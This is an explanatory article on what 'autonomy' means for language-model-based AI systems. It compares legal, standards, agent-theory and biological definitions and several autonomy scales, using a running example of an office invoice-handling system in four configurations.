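# Autonomy in AI systems and in their parts

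## Models, systems and an example in four arrangements

In artificial intelligence, autonomy means, roughly, that a system carries out a task without a person stepping in while it runs. Engineers have long used the word for machines such as driverless cars and drones. Over the past few years it has spread to software built on language models, such as programs that answer customers, write and test code, or order goods. A language model on its own only predicts how a piece of text continues. It cannot open a file, send a letter or start work when the post arrives. The finished product can do these things, and people call that product autonomous. Understanding what the word describes here requires knowing which parts the product has and what each of them does.

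### What a language model does

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of numerical values, its parameters or weights, which developers set by training. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | text so far; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. After the words "please pay within thirty", a trained model gives "days" a high probability and "giraffes" a very low one. To produce a sentence, other code has to use those probabilities to pick a token, add it to the text and run the function again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs. A *bare model* is a language model with nothing around it, which takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

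The useful behaviour comes from training. *What is AI?*, an explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that developers first give the model large amounts of language and the objective to "predict the next word". This pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want. They also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, which improves results on hard problems. This reasoning is also text, generated token by token like the rest of the output.

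Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed. A bare model therefore carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, and anything that affects its answer must be in its parameters or in the input.

### What the rest of the system adds

Other software has to supply what the model lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications. An *AI system*, in this usage, is one or more models plus the other components that let them receive inputs and have effects. A *component* is any part of the system, such as the model, a database, a piece of code, or a person whose approval the process requires.

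Developers call the code around a model its *scaffold*, or harness. The scaffold assembles the model's input, reads its output and determines what happens next. Much of what a scaffold can do depends on tools, which are operations outside the model, such as a database search or a bank transfer. The scaffold runs a tool when the model's output contains a request for it in an agreed format. For example, the model might produce only a line of text with the name of a search function and the order number 4471. The scaffold then recognises the format, runs the search and puts the result into the model's next input. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as turning language into executable actions.

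Memory is similarly indirect. The scaffold stores notes or records outside the model's weights and copies them into the input when they might be relevant. If a supplier changed its bank details last month, the scaffold can give the model that fact today without any change to the weights.

Scaffolds also differ in who decides the order of steps. In a *fixed workflow*, the programmer sets the order in advance and the model fills in one or more of the steps. In an *agent loop*, the model chooses the next step, the scaffold shows it the result, and this repeats until some stopping condition is met. Most writers now use "AI agents" to mean systems of this second kind. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as partly autonomous systems that perceive and act on their environment and use tools to reach specific goals.

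Even specialists often write loosely about models and systems. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that agents differ from earlier generative AI models because they can act and directly affect their environment. Taken literally, this compares a system, the agent, with a component, the model. If developers put one of those earlier models into a loop with tools, the resulting system would also act, though perhaps not well.

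### Where the model ends

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) showed how unsettled the vocabulary is when they collected existing definitions for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic records, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. There are fewer independent opinions than definitions, because many definitions copy or paraphrase earlier ones and some turned up in both searches. Most of those in laws and standards derive from the OECD's, which followed a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

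That lineage explains much of the confusion, because the OECD changed what it meant by a model. In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, like the floor plan that a warehouse robot consults. A separate part, the "operational logic", turned sensor input into recommendations or decisions, such as where to drive. The OECD's 2022 framework merged the two. Its diagram put the label "AI model" where the operational logic had been, while its text still called the model a representation and added that models "interact with" environments.

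Sun and colleagues reject that addition and conclude that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model". Their counterexample is a program that plays a video game. The model inside it outputs a probability for each possible move, and other code makes the move.

The OECD (2024) then published an explanatory memorandum on its revised definition of an AI system. In the passages quoted in the OECD explainer, the OECD acknowledges that the word "model" has different interpretations and settles on "a core component of an AI system", the one that derives outputs from inputs. This fits language models much better than the floor plan did. GPT-style models got their name because they began as statistical models of text. Later training makes them less faithful to that text (for instance, they produce less offensive language than their training data contains), but they are still considered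 models. However, Sun and colleagues count five senses of the word in the memorandum, from a component of the system to a rule that determines the system's actions, and "core component" alone does not specify which parts belong to the core.

Sun and colleagues' own proposal is narrower and is limited to systems built on neural networks. An AI model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, the exact specification of how the parameters turn an input into an output. An AI system consists of one or more such models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any further components. An element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The weights meet both conditions, as does an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that developers attach to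 a finished model. The system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before every conversation, is outside the model, and so is a database from which the scaffold retrieves documents. Temperature, the setting that governs how the code picks tokens from the model's probabilities, is also outside it. Architecture contains no trained values, but Sun and colleagues include it because the weights cannot compute anything without it.

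Under these definitions, a model can never be a system by itself. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act takes the same position and gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. Sun and colleagues, however, cite Sharkey and colleagues, who allowed in 2024 that a model could also be a system. Where to draw the line is a choice of definition, so no experiment could settle it, and Sun and colleagues grant that their boundary could look arbitrary. Companies do not keep to it, and often sell a model together with its filters and system prompt and call the whole bundle a model. OpenAI issued a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4. The narrow definition of a model is still very useful for thinking about autonomy, because it lets one hold the model constant and change everything else.

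A criminal case in Shanghai shows how much can depend on the parts of a system other than the model. In September 2025 a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the ability to write sexual text was a property of that model. The court looked instead at what the developers had added, including their changes to the system prompt and how they had configured the safety constraints. The case concerned blame, not autonomy, but the defendants' argument resembles one made in debates about agents, where people readily credit or blame the model for what a whole arrangement does.

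Sun and colleagues' definitions leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system or its surroundings.

### One model in an office

In this example, an office uses a language model to handle invoices that its suppliers send by email. The office changes the arrangement around the model but never retrains or replaces the model itself.

In arrangement A, a clerk pastes an invoice into a chat window and asks whether it looks right. The reply points out that the total does not match the listed items. She reads this, looks up the order herself and decides whether to pay. The model's output has travelled no further than her screen. (The OECD's 2019 scheme allowed sensors and actuators to be human, so one could even count the clerk as the part of a larger system that acts.)

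Arrangement B is a fixed workflow. A program takes each invoice that lands in a folder, puts its text into a prompt and has the model label it "valid" or "invalid". The program pays the valid ones through the bank's interface and sets the others aside, so the model's one-word output determines whether an invoice is paid.

Arrangement C replaces the workflow with an agent loop. The clerk hands over an invoice, and the model's output selects the next step: look up the order, write to the supplier, or pay. The scaffold carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which selects again. One invoice may take two steps and another nine, including a letter to the supplier. A clerk has to approve any payment before it goes out.

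Arrangement D uses the same loop and tools as C, but it starts by itself whenever mail arrives, and it pays sums below a limit, say 200 euros, without asking anyone. The software in C was just as able to send a payment. In D, the office has widened the system's *permission*, which is what a system may do without asking, as distinct from what it is able to do.

| Arrangement | What starts it | Who or what sets the order of steps | What the model's output determines | Who approves a payment |
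|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The clerk | The clerk | The wording of a reply | The clerk, who also makes it |
| B | An invoice in the folder | The programmer | One of two labels | Nobody |
| C | The clerk | The model, step by step | Which step comes next, and its content | The clerk, every time |
| D | Arriving mail | The model, step by step | Which step comes next, and its content | Nobody below the limit, the clerk above it |

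All four arrangements count as AI systems under Sun and colleagues' definition, including A, because a chat window is an interface to an environment. The distinction between model and system therefore does not separate what is autonomous from what is not. The four also cannot be placed in a simple order from least to most autonomous. B pays invoices with nobody watching, while C has to wait for a clerk, but the model's output directs far more of the work in C than in B.

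The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent by its parameters θ and its scaffold Σ, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and remaining control logic. It treats the agent's behaviour as the joint product of θ and Σ. In the office example, θ is the same in all four arrangements, so the model would return the same probabilities in A as in D if it were given the same text. The arrangements differ in what text reaches the model, when it arrives, and what happens to the output.

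Most people would call D autonomous, but not A. Between the two, the office changed the trigger, the tools, the control over the order of steps and the permission to pay, but not the model's weights. What difference, then, does the word "autonomous" describe?

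## What "autonomous" means

The word "autonomous" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and writers on machines use it to mean different things. Some mean that a machine works without anyone having to step in. Others mean that it can change its own goals, that it acts on what it has learned rather than on what its designer knew, or that it keeps itself in existence. A thermostat meets some of these standards, but no office software comes close to meeting the strictest ones. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about arrangement D and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

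The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, complained in a report on military systems that competing definitions of autonomy had confused developers, purchasing officers, operators and commanders. It added that debating the definitions had wasted time and money.

### Managing alone and being left alone

That report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write a paper of their own. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) separates two meanings of "autonomous" that people conflate in ordinary speech. *Self-sufficiency* is an entity's ability to take care of itself. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in the "autonomous region" of a country. Neither guarantees the other. A region may govern itself and still depend on its neighbours for food,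 and a very capable machine may have an operator who constantly overrules it.

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A failure would have been very expensive, and the agency did not fully trust the rovers' more advanced functions, so a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, because policy keeps a machine from doing what it is competent to do. The opposite error is over-trust, giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants.

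In the office, arrangement C resembles the rovers, because a clerk has to approve every payment, even though the software could send it itself. Moving from C to D increased the software's self-directedness but didn't change its self-sufficiency. Whether the move was wise depends on how well the system handles invoices. If the model tends to mistake forged invoices for real ones, both B and D are cases of over-trust.

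### Working without a person

European Union law includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI that companies sell or use in the EU. Point 1 of the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

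*Recital 12*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, explains the phrase about autonomy. AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability "to operate without human intervention". This is *operational independence*, which means carrying out a task without human intervention while the task is running. The Act treats it as a property of the system and its design, so a user who chooses to check every output does not take the system outside the definition.

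Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs very little independence to meet the autonomy condition. The guidelines describe a range from systems whose every function a person operates by hand to systems that run without any human involvement, "fully autonomously". Only the fully manual systems fail the condition. A system that needs a person to supply its input still passes if it generates the output by itself and nobody controls that output manually or specifies it "explicitly and exactly".

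A crane that moves only when its operator moves a lever would fail this test. Arrangement A would pass because the clerk does not write the model's reply, even though she pastes in each invoice and makes each payment herself. Few people would call her chat window autonomous, so the Act uses the word much more broadly than people do in everyday speech.

The Commission also classifies outputs by how they are used. A recommendation, such as which candidate to hire, is something that people will evaluate. If software applies the recommendation automatically, the Commission counts it as a decision. Suppose the model in the office outputs the word "valid". The same output is a recommendation if a clerk reads it and makes up her own mind, but a decision if the program in B pays the supplier because of it. The classification therefore depends entirely on the components around the model.

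The Act does not cover a payroll program, even though the program seems to have some independence in the sense of recital 12. Nobody steers it while it takes the month's hours, applies rules for wages and tax, and produces the payslips. But the legislators left out software that only executes rules written by people. The Commission's examples of such "basic data processing" include database queries and ordinary spreadsheets.

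The exclusion rests on the requirement that an AI system must infer, which the definition lists separately from autonomy. However, the Commission blurs this distinction somewhat by writing that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand" and that a system's capacity to infer is key to bringing about its autonomy. Read strictly, this could mean that a program without inference has no autonomy either. One could also argue that whoever writes an exact rule for a wage has specified the wage exactly.

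It seems better to treat the two conditions separately. The Commission lists them as two of seven elements and says the reference to autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its surroundings, not the technique behind it. On this reading, the payroll program has operational independence but fails to qualify as an AI system for another reason. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

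### Automatic or autonomous

The international technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses the older engineering term "automatic", and its synonym "automated", for a process or system that "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions. It reserves "autonomous" for a much rarer kind of system, one that can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or supervision. This ability is *goal independence*.

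The AI Act therefore uses "autonomy" for roughly what ISO/IEC call "automation". A note in the standard says that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of automation", which is the Act's phrase with "automation" in place of "autonomy". ISO/IEC also define an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, so an agent does not have to be autonomous under their definition.

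Arrangement B shows how far the two definitions differ. No person chooses the label or approves the payment, so B acts independently of human involvement and is autonomous in recital 12's sense.

To be autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense, B would have to be able to change its goal or its field of use by itself. For example, it might start sorting job applications, or it might try to keep the office's cash for as long as possible instead of trying to pay valid invoices. B cannot do this because the programmer fixed the two labels and what follows from each, and only a person can change them. ISO/IEC would call B automated. A company could therefore truthfully describe B as autonomous in a filing under the Act and as not autonomous in a document that follows the standard.

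D is less clear-cut. The office has assigned it to handle invoices, and it cannot move itself to another department. But the model's output may set interim aims, such as finding out why a total is wrong, and drop them when a supplier explains. ISO/IEC's definition uses only the word "goal", so it is unclear whether interim aims count. If they do, D is autonomous. But the definition lists the goal alongside the intended domain of use, which suggests that the committee meant the overall purpose. In that case, D is automated as well.

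Few existing products could qualify as autonomous on that reading. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the one its provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system with goal independence could depart from that purpose. ISO/IEC's definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", which is also hard to reconcile with a system that replaces its objectives, unless the people who defined them allowed for that.

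Some researchers on software agents take a view similar to ISO/IEC's. Bradshaw and colleagues report that Michael Luck and his colleagues wanted the self-generation of goals to be the defining characteristic of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues class this view under self-sufficiency, because it describes the machine in absolute terms and not in relation to anyone else. The classification is debatable, because a machine might generate goals without being able to reach any of them, and freedom to choose one's goals looks more like self-directedness.

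The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) distinguishes automated from autonomous systems differently. An automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. To achieve its goals, which someone else may set, an autonomous system must be able to compose different courses of action and select among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. D meets this condition because nobody specified in advance whether a given invoice will take two steps or nine. D is therefore autonomous under the board's definition but, on the likelier reading, only automated under ISO/IEC's.

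B falls between the board's two descriptions. Its steps run in a fixed order, but its label comes from a trained model rather than a handwritten rule. B selects between two outcomes without composing anything.

### Agents in an environment

In the 1990s computer scientists wanted to know what made the new software "agents" different from ordinary programs. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed defining an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda. Under this definition, the agent's actions also affect what it senses later.

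Franklin and Graesser used a payroll program as an example of what the definition excludes. The payslips it prints this month normally don't affect the data it receives next month, even though one could say that it senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. The program also lacks continuity over time, because it runs once and then waits to be called again.

Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an autonomous agent of the simplest sort. It switches on the heating, which warms the room and so changes what the thermostat senses next. Its "own agenda" is a temperature set by a householder, so they cannot have meant an agenda that the system chose for itself. Their criterion is therefore very different from goal independence, although "its own agenda" sounds much like "its own goals".

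By this definition, B resembles the payroll program. Its decision to pay today's invoice or not has no effect on the text of tomorrow's, and even if there were an effect, B would not connect the two. D can write to a supplier about a missing order number and read the answer when it arrives, so its earlier actions affect its later input.

*Intelligent Agents* (Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, 1995), which became a standard reference on the subject, gave a looser definition. It listed autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, meaning that the agent operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. The first condition is operational independence again. The second adds something, but "some kind of control" is so vague that a thermostat could meet it.

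The other three properties on their list are the ability to interact with other agents, timely response to changes, and what they called pro-activeness, meaning goal-directed behaviour in which the agent takes the initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings thus treated initiative as something other than autonomy. Many later writers fold it in, and when people are impressed that D begins work without a clerk, initiative may be what they have noticed. (D's initiative is modest, since arriving mail triggers it.)

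Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the textbook from which the OECD took its definition of an AI system, judge autonomy by where a system's behaviour comes from. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it senses and what it learns from that. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest, because evolution built in the assumption that it has the ball and it does not notice when that is false.

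The beetle has full operational independence, since no person is guiding it, but Russell and Norvig point out that it cannot depart from what it started with. A thermostat has the same limitation because it always responds to the temperature by the rule its maker built in.

Language models make this definition hard to apply. They learn to recognise an overdue notice by training on large amounts of text, without anyone writing a rule for it. A bare model has a good deal of autonomy in this sense if training counts as its own experience, but almost none if training counts as design, because its parameters stay fixed in use. Russell and Norvig were writing about agents that perceive while they act, which favours treating training as part of the design. D can still make some use of its own percepts, because the scaffold returns the result of every step to the model and the next step can depend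 on it. If the scaffold also stores notes from one invoice to the next, D can, unlike the beetle, correct a mistaken assumption, such as one about a supplier.

### Independent of whom, and in what

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued in *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003) that autonomy is a relation. Calling something autonomous without further detail is like calling someone taller without saying who they are taller than. A complete statement specifies who is autonomous, from whom, and about what.

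D is autonomous from the clerks about which supplier to write to and about payments below 200 euros, but not about larger payments. If the office rents access to the model, D is also not autonomous from the company that runs the model on its servers, because that company can withdraw it at any time.

Autonomy can also be relative to something other than a person. Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor, whom Bradshaw and colleagues cite as an example of the relative view, measured an agent's independence from its physical environment as well as from its social group. A thermostat is largely independent of the householder, who can go out for the day, but not of its environment, because the temperature of the room determines everything it does.

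Self-sufficiency is also relative to a task and a context. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that even the simplest machine can appear autonomous if both are sufficiently constrained. A home thermostat, for example, works well indoors but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that the term "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. That conclusion is too severe when the speaker specifies the task and situation, but speakers often don't.

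The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition treats autonomy as partly a relation between two parties. It requires the ability to choose among courses of action, but it also says that autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. In the office, the manager delegates, the decision is whether to pay, and the boundary is 200 euros. Bradshaw and colleagues had made the related point in 2013 that only people decide how authority passes to machines and bear responsibility for what follows.

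An engineer could therefore inspect all of D's code and every parameter of its model without finding out how autonomous it is in the board's sense. If the office set the limit to zero, the system would have less autonomy but the same abilities. The same holds for self-directedness. Abilities, however, are part of the software, so another office that installs a copy gets them too.

### Living systems

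Biologists and philosophers of biology use "autonomous" in a sense that has little to do with human supervision. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela used it for a form of organisation in which processes depend on one another in a closed circle. The processes continually regenerate the network that produces them, and in doing so they mark the system off from its surroundings. The clearest case is a living cell, whose chemical reactions build its membrane. Without the membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

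Alvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo placed more emphasis on energy and materials. In their 2004 account of "basic autonomy", a system must manage the flow of matter and energy through itself so that it can regulate both its own construction and its exchanges with the environment. A cell does this when it takes in sugar and uses the energy to repair the membrane that controls what comes in.

D, by contrast, does not build or repair the servers it runs on, or obtain their electricity. If a disk fails, a technician replaces it. D's goal concerns invoices, not its own continuation. Franklin and Graesser accepted both a bacterium and a thermostat as autonomous agents, but only the bacterium meets Varela's standard.

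Varela's criterion does not exclude artificial systems in principle, because it is about organisation. In 1974 he, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe had simulated a self-producing cell on a computer. It is open to dispute whether a simulated cell maintains itself or only represents something that would. None of the products that companies now sell as autonomous meets the biological definition. The definition is mainly useful as a warning against applying conclusions about organisms, which have an interest in staying alive, to software that merely runs unattended.

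### The definitions applied to five cases

In the comparison below, the thermostat is a simple one on a wall, and the payroll program calculates wages by fixed rules once a clerk has loaded the month's hours. Franklin and Graesser gave the verdicts on both in the row on agendas. The other verdicts come from applying each definition to the case, and a few could reasonably be different.

| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Bare model | Arrangement B | Arrangement D |
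|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence (AI Act) | Yes, but not an AI system | Yes, but not an AI system | Not a system, so the test does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Goal independence (ISO/IEC) | No | No | No | No | No, unless interim aims count |
| Pursuit of an agenda over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No intervention, and some control over actions (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Barely | Barely | No | Barely | Yes |
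| Reliance on its own percepts (Russell and Norvig) | No | No | Only if training counts | Only if training counts | In part |
| Relation to someone about something (Castelfranchi and Falcone) | From the householder, about when to heat | From the clerk, about the calculation | It takes no action to be autonomous about | From the clerks, about paying | From the clerks, about the steps and small payments |
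| Delegated choice among courses of action (Defense Science Board) | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, within the limit |
| Self-sufficiency and self-directedness (Bradshaw and colleagues) | Both, in an ordinary house | Both, until the tax rules change | Neither | Self-directed; self-sufficient if the labels are reliable | Self-directed within the limit; self-sufficient if its choices are reliable |
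| Self-maintenance (Varela, Moreno) | No | No | No | No | No |

The bare model's entry under the AI Act depends on the technicality that only systems count. Without that requirement, the model would pass the Commission's very low bar, since nobody specifies its probabilities by hand. In every other row, the model either fails or its result depends on how one regards its training, mostly because the definitions refer to actions and a bare model performs none.

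Nearly every system counts as autonomous under operational independence, including the chat window in A, while almost none does under goal independence or self-maintenance. So none of these three criteria explains why most people would call D autonomous but not A. The Defense Science Board's definition comes closest to matching that judgement, because D works through a sequence of steps that nobody specified, and somebody has given it the authority to finish the job.

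Operational independence is still the most common meaning, and it is practical because one can observe whether a person stepped in. It becomes much less vague when the speaker specifies, as Castelfranchi and Falcone ask, whom the system is independent of and for which task. For example, "D pays invoices below 200 euros without a clerk's approval" is far more informative than "D is autonomous", and an auditor could check it.

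### A model's "level of autonomy"

The AI Act applies the term "autonomy" to models as well as systems. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk. If it does, the model's provider has additional duties. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of the annex, includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" in point (e), which concerns benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* uses the same words, also about a model.

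EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) and Annex XIII unchanged. The amendment added "Agentic AI" to a new list of technology types for the bodies that check whether high-risk systems comply, and that entry refers to AI systems.

The wording in Annex XIII can affect whether a model is designated as a systemic risk. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission writes that a model's level of autonomy or its tool use can be decisive. It also quotes recital 97 there, under which models are not AI systems on their own. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system do not clarify the difference between systems and general-purpose models, which the Commission expressly left out.

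Taken literally, the two usages conflict. Recital 12 explains autonomy as independence of action, and a model on its own does not act. The annex makes more sense if a model's "level of autonomy" means how much a system built around it can do without human help. The rest of point (e) supports this reading, because it is about evaluations and the next item on its list is "the tools it has access to", which a model has only when a scaffold provides them. An evaluator who follows the annex therefore has to build a system around the model, and the level they report will depend partly on how good that system is.

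## Degrees of autonomy and autonomy over single functions

Arrangement D pays a 150-euro invoice by itself but has to wait for a clerk before it pays one of 900 euros. Classifying D as a whole as either autonomous or not hides that difference. Two remedies are to grade the whole system's autonomy on a scale and to assess each of its functions separately.

### Three scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the role that remains for the user, who may be a person or another AI agent:

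- L1, operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, as with Microsoft Copilot.
- L2, collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, while the user gives feedback but cannot take the controls.
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for something consequential.
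- L5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

Their running example resembles the invoice office. The model, the tools, the computer and the user's request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States) are the same at every level. At L1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At L5 the agent delivers the finished report, with data analysis and figures.

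*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades a system's autonomy by how far it depends on its principal, the person or group that directs it. Its six grades adapt the levels used for self-driving cars. A system at A.0 can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it carries out a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of them, with the principal ready to take over at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. Autonomy is one of four dimensions in the paper. Another is efficacy, a system's causal effect on its environment, so a highly autonomous system can still have little effect on the world.

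Of the three scales, the one in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems* has the most exact definitions and is the only one with a mathematical form. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos define its four levels by how often a user has to step in. They write u(t) for what the user sends to the system in time step t, and ⟨⟩ for no input.

- A0, non-autonomous: u(t) ≠ ⟨⟩ for every t. The user steers constantly, as with a remote-controlled robot.
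- A1, intermittent autonomous: steps with input and steps without it both keep recurring. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck now and then is an example.
- A2, eventually autonomous: after some time t the input stays empty, usually because the system has learned from its user.
- A3, fully autonomous: u(t) = ⟨⟩ for every t, apart from the goal that someone sets at the start.

A1 ranges from machines that need user input every second minute to machines that need it every millionth minute, or about once in two years. Kugele and colleagues therefore add a ratio, α, which is the share of time steps without user input. It is 0.5 in the first case and 0.999999 in the second.

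### Where the scales disagree

The placements below come from applying the wording of each scale to the four office arrangements, and some are open to argument.

| Arrangement | By the user's role (L1 to L5) | By dependence on a principal (A.0 to A.5) | By frequency of user input (A0 to A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chat window | L1, operator | A.0 or A.1 | A0 |
| B, fixed workflow | L5, observer, if it fits at all | A.1 | A3 |
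| C, agent loop with approval | L4, approver | A.3 | A0 or A1, depending on the time step |
| D, agent loop with a payment limit | L4, approver | A.4 | A1 |

The three scales agree only about A, which ranks last or ties for last on each. B is near the bottom of the second scale because it performs one narrow task, and at the top of the third because nobody interrupts it. Kugele and colleagues concede that an alarm clock, which someone sets once, technically reaches A2 or A3 as well. B meets Feng and colleagues' definition of L5 but doesn't fit their description of it, because an L5 agent plans its own work over long periods and B plans nothing.

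C and D are both at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The clerk is an approver in both, and the only difference is which payments need her approval, a condition that L4 explicitly lets the user customise. Yet most people would say that the change from C to D made the software autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale does separate them, because D can finish the whole job alone when the sum is below 200 euros.

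Kugele and colleagues' scale has its own difficulty, which is that the result depends on the length of the time step. Suppose an invoice in C takes five steps and the clerk acts at two of them, to start the work and to approve the payment. α is then 0.6 per step, which puts C at A1, but the clerk acts on every invoice, so C is non-autonomous if the time step is a whole invoice. For D, if five invoices in a hundred exceed the limit, α is 0.95 per invoice and 0.99 per step. These figures mean little unless whoever reports them also gives the unit of time.

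The labels are also easy to confuse. Kugele and colleagues use "A3" for full autonomy, while a system at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "A.3" still needs a principal for every critical decision.

### The 2012 objection to levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together, and that they suggest an aircraft or vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission.

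The task force's main argument is that a system can be at more than one level of autonomy at once, because it performs several functions at the same time. A drone might follow its waypoints by itself while an operator points its camera and a commander decides whether to change the plan. Each function has its own division of labour between human and computer, and that division may shift between take-off and landing. Instead of using levels, the task force wanted designers to state who or what performs each cognitive function, in which phase of the mission, and with what trade-offs. For instance, automation that gives more precise results in situations its designers understood may be more brittle in others.

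D is in this position. While it waits for a clerk to approve 900 euros, it could be writing to another supplier with nobody watching. "L4" describes only the first of these activities.

This is a strong objection to giving a whole system one level, but not to giving a level to a single function. The board also observed that autonomy is a continuum. That alone is only a weak objection to scales, since people can divide a continuum into levels as long as they know where each level begins and ends.

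Scales of autonomy also have uses outside the design of military systems, which was the use the board was judging. Developers can use Feng and colleagues' levels to identify which controls they must build. An L2 agent needs a way to hand work back and forth, and an L4 agent needs a way to request approval, with settings for when to request it. Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

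The board's objection only partly applies to certificates, because an agent's maximum level is well defined even if its functions are at different levels. Certificates would still leave out the differences between functions. If D looks up orders at L5 and makes large payments at L4, its maximum is L5, and a buyer who reads only the certificate learns nothing about the safeguard on payments.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want grades so that regulators can match oversight to the system, and they suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows may need very little oversight. B, a predefined workflow at A.1, is a counterexample because it sends money to anyone whose invoice the model labels "valid". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate measure of efficacy would catch some of this danger, which is a good reason not to use the autonomy grade alone. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an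 L5 agent that earns money by itself may be no more dangerous than an L4 agent that needs one click from a user to do the same.

### One function at a time

Kugele and colleagues hold that autonomy is a property of individual functions. Their example is a car that drives itself but lets the passengers choose the music. The car is autonomous in driving but "heteronomous", meaning under someone else's control, in music. They consider a whole system autonomous if all its functions are, and not autonomous if none are. They do not classify systems that have some of each, and they restrict their four levels to systems with a single function.

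The entry for D in the table therefore does not strictly follow their rules, because it treats "handling invoices" as one function. Taken separately, choosing the next step and making small payments are fully autonomous, and making large payments is non-autonomous, if each payment counts as one time step. D's α of 0.95 came from averaging payments that never involve a clerk with payments that always do. Some degrees of autonomy result only from grouping functions like this, but a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck at unpredictable moments needs occasional help with a single function, and dividing that function further would not remove the need.

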